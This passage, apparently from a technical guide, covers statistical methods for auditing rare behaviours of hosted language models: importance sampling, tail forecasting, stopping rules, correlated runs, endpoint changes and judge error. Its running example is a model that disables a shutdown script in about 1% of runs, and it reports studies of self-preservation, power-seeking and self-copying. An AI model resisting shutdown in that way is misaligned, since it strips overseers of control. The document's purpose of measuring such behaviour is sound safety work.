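A higher temperature is one possible choice of q. In the three-token example from the first section, token C has a probability of 0.59% at T = 1 and 5.7% at T = 2, so each C drawn at T = 2 gets a weight of 0.104. An auditor who makes 300 draws at T = 2 will see about 17 Cs, compared with about 2 at T = 1. The weighted estimate is as precise as one from about 3,000 draws at T = 1.

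The gain shrinks quickly in longer texts because, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains, the weight of a whole text is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the model draws more tokens from the same toy distribution at T = 2 after the decisive one, each multiplies the average squared weight by about 1.17, which makes the estimate noisier without adding information. After 15 such tokens the tenfold gain is gone, and after 100 the estimate is too noisy to use. The method works better if the auditor raises the temperature only for the decisive tokens and returns to T = 1 for the rest, where the ratio is 1.

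On a hosted model, each missing control breaks a different step:

- If the provider fixes the temperature, the auditor cannot make the draws from q.
- If the provider withholds token probabilities, the auditor can make the draws but cannot calculate their weights. A short list of the likeliest alternatives is not enough for an exact answer, because the softmax formula sums over the whole vocabulary.
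- Without prefill, the auditor cannot change the temperature partway through an answer.

Broadwater raises the temperature without reweighting the results, and compares this to how reliability engineers expose electronics to heat or vibration to make hidden faults appear sooner.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built a different q by adding a vector to the internal activations of open-weight models, which made the models less likely to refuse. To keep the importance weights stable, they mixed the modified model's probabilities with the original's and switched back to the original partway through the answer. They tested the method on 313 harmful requests and compared its estimates with direct counts from 10,000 samples per request. The estimates generally matched the counts while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

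That comparison excluded requests with a direct count of zero, so it doesn't confirm the method's estimates of much smaller probabilities. Even the direct counts are uncertain at this level, since ten positives in 10,000 samples give a Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.05% to 0.18%.

The direct counts also show how much a single run per prompt can miss. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely token. With 10,000 samples at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Wording also affected the probability of a harmful answer. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Angell and colleagues estimated this probability at about one in eight million for the original wording and 28% for the most harmful of 25 paraphrases. An auditor of a hosted model cannot use their method, because it requires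 the weights.

Other recent methods also need access to the model's internals. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimated how often random inputs would make small models produce a particular token, for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. One approach used gradients, which show how each input token affects the output, to search for inputs that produce the token. The other fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations or scores and extrapolated into its tail. Both beat ordinary sampling, and the search did better. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that one of the extrapolation methods treats two components of the activations as independent when they are only uncorrelated, which can bias the estimate.

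### Restarting from promising points

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that draws every sample from the unmodified model but takes more of them from unfinished texts that seem likely to end in the rare behaviour. The auditor therefore needs a way to have the model continue a partial text, but does not need a temperature setting or token probabilities.

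An auditor needs prefill to restart a hosted model in the middle of an answer, but in an agentic test the auditor can resend a saved conversation from the end of any turn without it. Suppose the model opens the shutdown script in 5% of runs and then disables it in 20% of those, for an overall rate of 1%. The auditor makes 300 runs up to the point where the model might open the script, and it does so in about 15. Continuing each of those 15 conversations 20 times adds 300 continuations, and the model disables the script in about 60 of them. The estimated overall rate is 15/300 × 60/300, or 1%.

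If all 15 conversations have the same 20% chance of ending in resistance, this estimate is about as precise as one from 1,300 complete runs. In practice the chance will differ between conversations, so continuations of the same conversation are not independent evidence and the gain in precision is smaller. The method also misses any run in which the model resists without first opening the script, so an auditor should also complete some of the other 285 runs.

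### Extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts

Jones and colleagues address a different problem. An auditor can test perhaps 1,000 prompts, but the most dangerous prompt among 100,000 may be much worse than any of them. Their forecasts use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt, which is the chance that one output shows the behaviour.
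2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to find the score that one prompt in n should exceed, ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line is an assumption. For many distributions the extreme values follow a pattern called the Gumbel distribution, for which it holds. In practice, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose 1 shutdown scenario in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1%, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 5%. The line then continues as follows:

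| Share of scenarios | Elicitation probability at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28% | Forecast |

To test the Gumbel method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base versions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method of fitting a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time,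 compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

They also tested self-preservation, power-seeking and a model's attempts to copy itself elsewhere, using two-option questions and 100,000 different system prompts. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. When no test prompt had pushed the probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the average error rose to 0.14. Answering a two-option question is also much easier than sabotaging a shutdown script over many steps, so these results may not carry over to the running example.

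The first step of most of these experiments relied on token probabilities. In the experiments on dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues usually calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which ignores every other way of giving the same instructions. They also measured the probability of a key word after supplying the words before it, which requires prefill. An auditor of a current reasoning model cannot make either measurement.

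Repeated sampling can replace this step, but it requires many outputs per prompt. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues drew 100 outputs per prompt, or 500 if very few prompts produced the behaviour, and counted how many contained the key word. The high scores often still fell roughly on a line, and forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.17 on average. In three quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether it would exceed 50%.

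For an outside auditor, running 100 scenarios 100 times each means 10,000 runs. Counting also measures small probabilities poorly, since a scenario with a rate of 0.1% produces no positives in 100 runs 90% of the time. Because the line uses only the ten highest scores, the auditor could run each scenario 20 times, keep the 20 scenarios with the most positives and give those 100 fresh runs each, for a total of 4,000 runs. Including the first-round results in the final estimates would exaggerate the rates, because the selected scenarios' high counts were partly due to chance. The short first round will also miss some scenarios, since one with a 5% rate produces no positives in 20 runs 36% of the time.

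### Stopping when a positive appears

All the intervals so far assume that the auditor fixed the number of runs in advance. Stopping the shutdown test the first time the model resists breaks this assumption, though an auditor may be tempted to do so because they have a transcript to show.

An auditor who stops at the first positive, on run N, estimates the rate as 1/N. For a true rate of 1%, this estimate averages 4.7%, because a positive in the first few runs gives a very high estimate and the auditor makes no further runs that could lower it. The Wilson interval contains a true rate of 1% in 97% of audits with 300 planned runs, but in only 84% of audits that stop at the first positive. The Clopper-Pearson interval keeps its stated coverage under this particular stopping rule, although its upper limit is higher than necessary.

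An auditor who stops at the first positive can correct for that rule by calculating how likely the positive was to come so early or so late. If it comes at run 40, the 95% interval is 0.06% to 9.0%. This is very wide, so it is better to plan to stop at the third positive or a later one. When the auditor stops at the r-th positive, on run N, (r − 1)/(N − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the rate for r ≥ 2. If the third positive comes at run 300, the estimate is 0.67% and the 95% interval is 0.2% to 2.4%. An auditor who had planned 300 runs and found three positives would report 1% and an interval of 0.2% to 2.9%. The transcripts could be identical in both cases, so a report has to state the stopping rule.

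Extending an audit after a disappointing result causes a different error, which Clopper-Pearson limits do not prevent. Suppose an auditor wants to exclude a rate of 1% and plans 299 runs. One run is positive, so the auditor continues to 473, the number the earlier table gives for one positive. If a second run is positive by then, the auditor continues to 628. Each calculation is correct for an audit planned at that length, but the model has had three chances to pass, so one with a true rate of 1% would pass 9.3% of the time instead of 5%.

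Sequential methods let the auditor check the results after every run. One simple version keeps a running score that compares two rates chosen in advance, here 1% and 0.1%. The score starts at 1. After each clean run, the auditor multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, because a clean run is about 1.009 times as likely at the lower rate. After each positive, the auditor divides it by 10, because a positive is one tenth as likely at the lower rate. If the score reaches 20, the auditor can stop and exclude rates of 1% or more.

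This works because the score does not tend to grow when the true rate is 1%. Its expected value after the next run is

0.99 · (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 · (0.001/0.01) = 1

times its current value, and less than that if the rate is higher. A score that starts at 1 and has no upward tendency has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the auditor looks. The price is modest. A model that never resists passes after 332 runs instead of 299, and one that resists once passes after 587 instead of 473.

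Some published methods instead stop sampling at a set level of precision. *SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026) recommends sampling until the confidence interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out, with a Wilson interval for yes-or-no results. For rare behaviour, this rule ends an audit soonest when no positives have been found. With a target width of two percentage points, an audit with no positives can stop after 189 runs, while one with three needs about 385. If the true rate is 1%, 15% of audits would stop at 189 runs and report an estimate of zero. Their interval, from 0% to 2%, would still contain the true rate, so stopping early does little harm if the auditor reports the interval and the stopping rule along with the estimate.

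## Runs that are not independent and endpoints that change

The intervals in the previous section are calculated as if the 300 runs were independent. Runs on a hosted model often are not, because they share a prompt or reach the provider's servers while the servers are in the same condition. An auditor who ignores this dependence reports an interval that is too narrow, and adding runs can make the error worse. The provider can also change the endpoint partway through an audit.

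### When the state of the server matters

Let s be the serving state, everything about the provider's system that can affect a run: the batch, the hardware, the software version and any fault at the time. Let p(s) be the rate in state s, and p the average rate over all states.

If the state is drawn independently for each run, each run is positive with probability p, the average rate, regardless of the other runs, so the count of positives is still binomial. The noise that Fu and colleagues measured, in which other requests in the batch shift a request's token probabilities, therefore does not invalidate the interval as long as the batches are unrelated from run to run.

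If all n runs share one state, the variance of the number of positives k becomes

Var(k) = n · p(1 − p) + n(n − 1) · Var(p(s))

The first term is the ordinary binomial variance. The second appears because a state that raises the rate raises it for every run. Dividing both terms by n² gives the variance of the estimated rate k/n. As the number of runs grows, the first term then shrinks, but the second stays close to Var(p(s)).

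Suppose the model resists shutdown in 0.5% of runs in half of all serving states and in 1.5% of runs in the other half, so the average rate p is 1%. The auditor makes all the runs in one session, during which the state doesn't change.

| Runs in one session | Standard error if independent | Actual standard error | Equivalent independent runs | How often the Clopper-Pearson interval contains 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
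| 300 | 0.57 points | 0.76 points | 171 | 96% |
| 3,000 | 0.18 points | 0.53 points | 350 | about 20% |
| 30,000 | 0.06 points | 0.50 points | 391 | almost never |

The small audit's interval contains the average rate because it is wide enough to cover the rates in both states. The large audit measures the rate in a single state very precisely, so its interval misses the average. In this example, no number of runs in one session can estimate the average more precisely than p(1 − p)/Var(p(s)), or 396, independent runs would.

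The narrow interval would be correct for the rate during that session, but few readers of an audit are interested in a single afternoon. The spread between 0.5% and 1.5% is hypothetical, and an outside auditor has no direct way to measure the real one.

### Repeated runs of the same prompt

Shared prompts cause the same problem, usually on a larger scale. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance in outcomes that comes from differences between prompts. It is 0 if every prompt has the same rate and 1 if every prompt always gives the same result. With m runs on each prompt, the design effect, which is the factor by which this dependence inflates the variance, is

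design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of runs divided by the design effect. (The shared-state formula is the same calculation with sessions in place of prompts. In the example above, ρ is only 0.0025, but m is the whole audit.)

With 20 prompts, 50 runs each and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so 1,000 runs are worth about 64. More runs on those 20 prompts would hardly help, because the effective sample size can never exceed 20/0.3, or 67. More prompts help a great deal:

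| How the auditor divides 1,000 runs | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 20 prompts, 50 runs each | 15.7 | 64 |
| 100 prompts, 10 runs each | 3.7 | 270 |
| 500 prompts, 2 runs each | 1.3 | 769 |
| 1,000 prompts, 1 run each | 1 | 1,000 |

This correction applies when "rate" means the average over a population of prompts that the auditor sampled. If the claim covers only those 20 prompts, differences between them add no uncertainty, because the auditor has tested them all. The variance is then below the binomial figure, and the 1,000 runs are worth 1,000/(1 − 0.3), or about 1,430, independent runs. A claim about one prompt needs no such correction, because every run uses that prompt. A shared serving state matters for all three kinds of claim.

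When a behaviour is rare, the sample may miss every prompt that can trigger it. Suppose 3.3% of shutdown scenarios lead the model to resist in 31% of runs, and the rest never do. The average rate is about 1% and ρ is about 0.3. An auditor who draws 20 scenarios has a 51% chance of drawing none that trigger resistance. If that happens, all 1,000 runs show no resistance, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3%, less than a third of the true rate.

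The auditor cannot correct for this afterwards by estimating ρ from the data, because 1,000 zeros have no variance from which to estimate it. Counting scenarios instead of runs is safer. With no positives in 20 scenarios, the 95% one-sided upper limit on the share of scenarios that readily produce the behaviour is 14%.

### Correlations measured in agent tests

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured ρ for models that search the web and use tools. They used the 165 validation questions from GAIA, a public set with three levels of difficulty, and a random 50 of the 824 questions in FRAMES, a public set that requires combining facts from several documents. They ran most of these questions 64 times per model. The last column below applies the design effect to their results.

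| Test | Model with web search | Runs | ρ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, level 1 | GPT-4o | 3,392 | 0.561 | 93 |
| GAIA, level 1 | GPT-5 | 3,392 | 0.774 | 68 |
| GAIA, level 3 | GPT-4o | 1,664 | 0.304 | 83 |
| GAIA, level 3 | GPT-5 | 1,664 | 0.629 | 41 |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 3,200 | 0.735 | 68 |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 3,200 | 0.496 | 99 |

Thousands of runs therefore provided only as much evidence about the wider population of questions as fewer than 100 independent runs would have. The paper's confidence intervals are consistent with this. GPT-4o answered 22.7% of level 1 questions correctly, with an interval from 14.0% to 31.4%, or about 8.7 points on either side. The ordinary binomial formula, which Mustahsan and colleagues also present for calculating error bars, would have given 1.4 points on either side.

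Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high ρ as good news because it means that a model succeeds or fails at the same questions each time. That is reasonable for someone building a product on the model. For an auditor with a limited budget, a high ρ means that repeating a question reveals little, so the money should go to new questions. In Mustahsan and colleagues' own budget calculation, 400 runs spread over 100 questions give a 68% lower standard error than 400 runs on 10 questions when the variance between questions is five times the variance between runs.

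A small pilot will probably overstate ρ. For GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest level, the estimate fell from 0.428 with two runs per question to 0.304 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate the variance between questions from each question's average score, and an average of two runs contains a lot of run-to-run noise, which inflates that variance.

These figures come from questions that models answered correctly 7% to 77% of the time. The value of ρ for resisting shutdown could be quite different, so an auditor planning a study should try several values. Mustahsan and colleagues also counted any run that took longer than 120 seconds as a wrong answer. A slowdown at the provider, which is an ordinary example of a shared serving state, could therefore have turned many runs into failures at once.

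### What went wrong at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is the best public account of a shared serving state at a major provider. It describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Models and dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for longer inputs | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; fix deployed on 4 September and complete on Anthropic's own platform by 16 September | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August |
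| Misconfigured servers | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | Very unlikely tokens sometimes got a high probability, such as Thai characters in an English answer |
| A compiler bug in the code that selects tokens | Haiku 3.5, late August to 4 September; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The most likely token sometimes dropped out of consideration |

Anthropic did not publish the share of requests affected by the second and third faults. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes a company notice according to which the problem with Opus 4.1 lasted 56.5 hours, from the evening of 25 August to the early morning of 28 August. An auditor who made all 300 runs on 26 August would have had no runs from outside that period to compare them with.

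These faults differ from ordinary batching noise, which mostly averages out. A fault that makes unlikely tokens likely can raise the rate of a rare behaviour many times over. The compiler bug also appeared only at certain batch sizes, so whether it affected a request could depend on how much other traffic there was.

The misrouting's effect on an audit depends on how runs share a state. Anthropic describes its routing as "sticky", meaning that once a request had reached a wrong server, its follow-ups were likely to go there too. Each run of a shutdown test takes many requests, so whole runs could have gone to the wrong servers. Suppose the model resists in 1% of runs on healthy servers and 3% on wrong ones, and 16% of traffic is misrouted. If each run is routed independently, the number of runs in which the model resists is binomial, with an average rate of 1.32%. If the auditor's whole session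 stays on one kind of server, the design effect for 300 runs is 2.2, so they give about as much information as 134 independent runs. It is unclear from Anthropic's account whether separate conversations from one customer were routed together this way.

The faults also varied by platform. At the peak, misrouting affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon's cloud and less than 0.0004% through Google's, and the other two faults did not affect outside platforms. Two auditors who tested "Claude Sonnet 4" through different platforms in the same week could therefore have tested different systems.

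Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page on its status site, announced on 12 September that the company had identified the causes of the degradation, more than five weeks after the first fault began. Anthropic's evaluations had missed the degradation, partly because they were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An outside auditor who counts three positives in 300 runs is much less likely to notice such a problem.

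### Changes since then

A case from spring 2026 involved the software around the model. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes affected Claude Code (its programming assistant), its Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents) and Claude Cowork (another of its products):

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. It told users in the product, and reversed the change on 7 April.
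- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier thinking in any session that had once been idle for more than an hour. It fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic says that its API was unaffected, so the changes would not have affected an audit that sent requests straight to the endpoint. They might have affected a shutdown test built on the Agent SDK. The second change could plausibly alter the result of such a test, because a model that has lost its earlier reasoning may no longer have a record of why it was leaving the shutdown script alone.

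Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for changes across many providers by sending the same tiny request every hour to 189 endpoints for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which many companies host and where users might expect the most stability. One was at xAI and none were at OpenAI. Finding no changes in 6.9 years of combined observation across OpenAI's 19 endpoints is compatible, by the rule of three, with a rate of up to 0.43 detectable changes per endpoint per year.

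The researchers could not confirm these suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply to their questions, and Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, used a different method on 53 cheap endpoints and found 8 lasting changes in 23 days, a rate of 2.4 per endpoint per year. They could match one of these changes to a public record. On 29 January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to an entirely different 14-billion-parameter model. The company listed the switch in its changelog, but a script using the old name would have kept running. At the rates in these two studies, a two-week audit has roughly a 3% to 9% chance of encountering a change. The chance may well be lower for the large companies'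 flagship models.

### Falling back to another model

An auditor can also switch models accidentally through a setting. Claude Opus 5 has safety classifiers, separate filters that refuse some cybersecurity requests. Anthropic's optional "fallbacks" parameter, still in beta, automatically reruns a refused request on another model, which can be Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity refusals.

This fallback is useful in a product, but it distorts an audit. Suppose the classifier refuses the decisive step in 10% of shutdown runs because disabling a script looks like hacking. Suppose also that Opus 5 resists in 1% of the remaining runs, and Opus 4.8 would resist in 10% of the runs it takes over. With fallback on, the audit would report 1.9% resistance for "Claude Opus 5", although Opus 4.8 produced more than half of the positives. With fallback off, it would report 0.9% resistance and 10% refusals,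 which accurately describes the endpoint's behavior. The auditor should omit the fallback parameter, check that any borrowed agent software also omits it, and count refusals separately using the stop reason in the response.

### Spreading and interleaving runs

The simplest defence against a shared serving state is to sample more states. If the auditor splits n runs into sessions of m runs each, and the states of different sessions are independent, the design effect depends on m instead of n. In the earlier example, where the rate is 0.5% in half of all states and 1.5% in the rest, 3,000 runs give:

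| Schedule | Standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| One session of 3,000 | 0.53 points | 350 |
| 10 days, 300 runs a day | 0.24 points | about 1,710 |
| 30 days, 100 runs a day | 0.20 points | 2,400 |

Sessions ten minutes apart are probably too close together, because a fault like Anthropic's lasts for days. It is better to spread them across different hours and days of the week. But a longer audit is more likely to include a permanent change to the endpoint, so the auditor should record the time of every run and be ready to report results from before and after the change separately.

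Comparisons need more care than single rates. Suppose an auditor makes 3,000 runs on Monday with an e-mail that says nobody is monitoring the model, and 3,000 on Tuesday with one that says somebody is. The wording has no effect, but a change in the serving state lowers the rate from 1.5% to 0.5% overnight. The expected counts are then 45 positives on Monday and 15 on Tuesday. This difference would be highly significant in a standard test (p of about 0.0001), and the auditor would publish a finding that wrongly attributes the server's effect to monitoring.

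Interleaving the two conditions throughout both days prevents this, because each condition then gets half its runs in each state and the expected counts are 30 and 30. It is best to randomise the order within small blocks, say two runs of each condition, in case the server's behaviour changes on a regular cycle. This takes only some planning.

Interleaving helps less when an audit compares two models. It equalises anything both models share, such as the auditor's own software, the simulated tools and the judge, but it cannot cancel a fault that affects only one of them, as the faults at Anthropic mostly did. To account for such a fault, the auditor has to find out whether an endpoint changed.

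### Control prompts

Changes to the model are hard to detect from the audit's own results because positives are so rare. If a change adds 0.4 to the score of one option in every two-way choice, a rate of 1% rises to 1.5%, and an auditor needs about 8,200 runs before the change and as many after for an 80% chance of detecting it. The same change moves a control prompt whose answers are normally split 50:50 to 60:40, which takes only about 395 requests before and as many after to detect with the same probability. Those requests can also be a few tokens long, whereas a shutdown run takes thousands.

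Control prompts are very cheap when an endpoint returns token probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Batching makes these values vary between identical requests, so the researchers averaged each token's log probability over many requests in each of two periods, then took the average absolute difference between the periods. A permutation test shuffles the requests between the periods many times to see how often chance alone gives a difference as large. On altered versions of five small models, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. But only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned token probabilities, and most of the newest reasoning models do not.

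The 2026 method, B3IT, needs only the output text. It uses border inputs, which are prompts whose two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. Suppose the two scores are tied and a change to the model raises one of them by 0.01. At T = 1, that token's probability goes from 50% to 50.25%, which is very hard to detect. At T = 0.01, it goes to 73%. Lowering the temperature toward zero therefore makes tied prompts more sensitive to changes in the model, but it makes prompts with a clear favourite useless for detecting them.

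To find border inputs, Chauvin and colleagues sent short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and kept those that gave more than one answer. They sampled five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference, then three times each at every later check. The method gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one 90% of the time, and hourly checks cost about $2 a year. The best earlier text-only method cost $67 a year to do nearly as well.

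B3IT found border inputs on about three quarters of the 131 commercial endpoints tested. It failed on two with hidden reasoning because the first token was not visible. Claude Opus 5 presents two problems for an auditor, since Anthropic fixes the temperature and omits the thinking text by default.

### Testing whether two sets of outputs match

For endpoints like these, the auditor can compare whole answers at the default temperature. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced this approach for language models as a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of outputs could have come from the same distribution. One set can come from a trusted copy of the model or from the same endpoint at an earlier date. Their test works as follows:

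1. Collect about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts from each source, cut off at 50 tokens.
2. Score the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token.
3. Add the average similarity within the first set to the average within the second, and subtract twice the average similarity between the sets. If the sources match, the result should be near zero.
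4. Shuffle the answers between the sets many times and see how often the result is as large as the one observed.

In simulations, the test detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model with a median power of 77.4%. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models as different from the weights Meta had released, at a cost of less than $1 per endpoint.

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on computer code and then tested it by having it continue Wikipedia articles. The test still detected the change more than half the time after 42 training steps. Auditors' control prompts therefore don't have to resemble the shutdown scenario, at least when a provider has retrained the whole model.

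Later work found that the same test has limits. In *Log Probability Tracking*, it did much worse on very small changes, ranking a changed model above an unchanged one only 67% of the time. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports power below 20%, and often close to 5%, against compressed versions of smaller models. That study also found large differences between honest copies of one model running on different serving software, and concluded that such tests cannot be fully trusted. The differences between honest copies are less damaging for an auditor, because a change in serving software can itself shift a rate.

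Some newer tests suit closed models better than others. The rank-based test in *DiFR* (2025) compares each answer from the endpoint with about 100 from a copy of the model on the auditor's own hardware, so it works only for models with open weights. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) proposes one fixed set of ordinary-language prompts for all endpoints and accumulates evidence with e-values, which work like the running score in the previous section. E-values are useful for daily monitoring because they keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, whereas a conventional 5% test repeated every day for 30 days has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent.

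An alarm from any of these tests does not show whether the model's rate of resisting shutdown has changed. A harmless server update can trigger an alarm, and the tests could miss a change confined to shutdown scenarios. After an alarm, the auditor should split the runs at that date, compare the results from before and after, and make more runs on the current version. Discarding the earlier runs because their results look odd would bias the estimate.

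### Hosted auditor and judge models

In an automated audit, the auditor and judge models are usually hosted too, so the problems described in this section can also affect them. A change in the judge looks just like a change in the tested model.

Judge errors already distort rare rates when nothing changes. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the judge flags. If p is the true rate, the share of runs it flags is

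apparent rate = sensitivity · p + false-positive rate · (1 − p)

If the true rate is 0.5%, a test with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 1.4% of runs (0.45% true positives plus 0.995% false positives). Reporting that figure as the true rate would overstate it nearly threefold. In 1,000 runs, about 10 of the 14 flagged transcripts would be false positives.

If an update then raised the judge's false-positive rate from 1% to 2%, the apparent rate would jump to 2.4% with no change in the tested model. Judge errors can also hide real differences between models even when the error rates stay constant. At the original 1% false-positive rate, a second model with a true rate of 1%, twice the first model's, would have an apparent rate of 1.9%, only about 1.3 times the first model's apparent rate.

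An auditor who knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

p = (apparent rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The judge's error rates are hard to estimate precisely enough. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 5 of 500 transcripts that people have confirmed are innocent. The estimated false-positive rate is 1%, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 2.3%. Across that interval, the corrected rate in the example falls from 1.2% to below zero. If a person reads the 14 flagged transcripts and removes the false positives, the auditor only has to correct for missed cases, by dividing by the judge's sensitivity.

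Mustahsan and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini as their judge without checking how consistently it scored, and expected its effect to be minimal. That is plausible for questions with a short correct answer, but judgments can differ much more on whether a model "tried to prevent" its own shutdown.

Unlike the tested model, a judge has input that doesn't change. The auditor can save every transcript and score them all in one period at the end, mixing the order of the compared models so that a judge update can't fall between one model and the next. A few dozen transcripts that people have already scored can serve as controls. If the judge's scores on these controls change, the auditor can score everything again.

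Variation in the auditor model is harder to deal with because it affects what the audit measures. An auditor model that becomes more persuasive, or starts refusing to write some scenarios, changes the population of tests and therefore the average rate. If it improvises each conversation, two tested models also face different situations, so some of the difference between their results is due to chance. The human auditor can reduce this by generating and saving one set of scenarios and using it for every tested model. Later turns will still differ because the auditor model responds to what the tested model does. Runs that start from the same saved scenario also form a group, so the design effect applies to them as well for any claim beyond those scenarios.

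## Rate limits, cost and missing runs

Providers limit how many requests a customer can send each minute and how much the customer can spend each month. An audit of 300 runs usually fits within these limits. Larger audits can take weeks, and some of their runs will fail. If runs are more likely to fail when the model misbehaves, the audit will underestimate how often it misbehaves.

### How rate limits work

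OpenAI's *Rate limits* describes separate per-minute limits on requests and tokens, and a customer has to stop on reaching either one. With limits of 20 requests and 150,000 tokens, for example, 20 very short requests use up the minute's allowance. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes separate limits on input and output tokens. Both companies apply the limits to a whole organisation, so two teams at the same institute share one allowance.

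Anthropic enforces rate limits with a "token bucket", an allowance that refills continuously instead of resetting every minute. A limit of 60 requests per minute may work as one request per second, so a script that sends all 60 at once can get errors even though it stays within the published limit.

A request above the rate limit gets a 429 error instead of an answer, often with the number of seconds to wait. OpenAI counts failed requests towards the per-minute limit, so a script that keeps resending can keep itself blocked. The usual remedy is exponential backoff, which means waiting longer after each failure, with a small random delay added so that parallel runs don't all retry at once. OpenAI's software libraries retry automatically, but only a set number of times.

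An auditor can also get errors while staying within the limits. OpenAI rejects requests when traffic grows too quickly. Its rule of thumb is that customers who have reached a million input tokens per minute should increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, going from one million to 40 million takes more than two hours. A different error (503) means the model is overloaded.

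When an organisation reaches its monthly spending cap at Anthropic, every request fails until the first day of the next month unless Anthropic grants a higher limit.

### How many runs the limits allow

A token limit sets a maximum number of runs:

runs per hour = 60 × tokens per minute / tokens per run

The table applies this to a run that uses 50,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens, under the limits the two companies published in late November 2026. Runs on Claude reach the input limit first.

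| Model and tier | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute | Monthly cap | Most runs per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Build | 5,000 | 1 million | $500 | 1,030 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Launch | 10,000 | 4 million | $5,000 | 4,140 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Grow | 15,000 | 40 million | $200,000 | 41,400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Start | 4,000 | 2 million in, 400,000 out | $500 | 2,400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Build | 10,000 | 5 million in, 1 million out | $1,000 | 6,000 |
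| Claude Opus 5.5, Scale | 13,000 | 10 million in, 2 million out | $200,000 | 12,000 |

Even the lowest tiers allow 300 such runs in under 20 minutes. At $0.90 per run (calculated below), however, an auditor on OpenAI's Build tier running at full speed would reach the $500 cap after 555 runs, or about 32 minutes. Moving up is easy, since an organisation reaches the Grow tier once it has bought $500 of credit in total. Anthropic assigns tiers by usage history and account standing, and may start new customers on an "Evaluation" tier with lower limits than those in the table.

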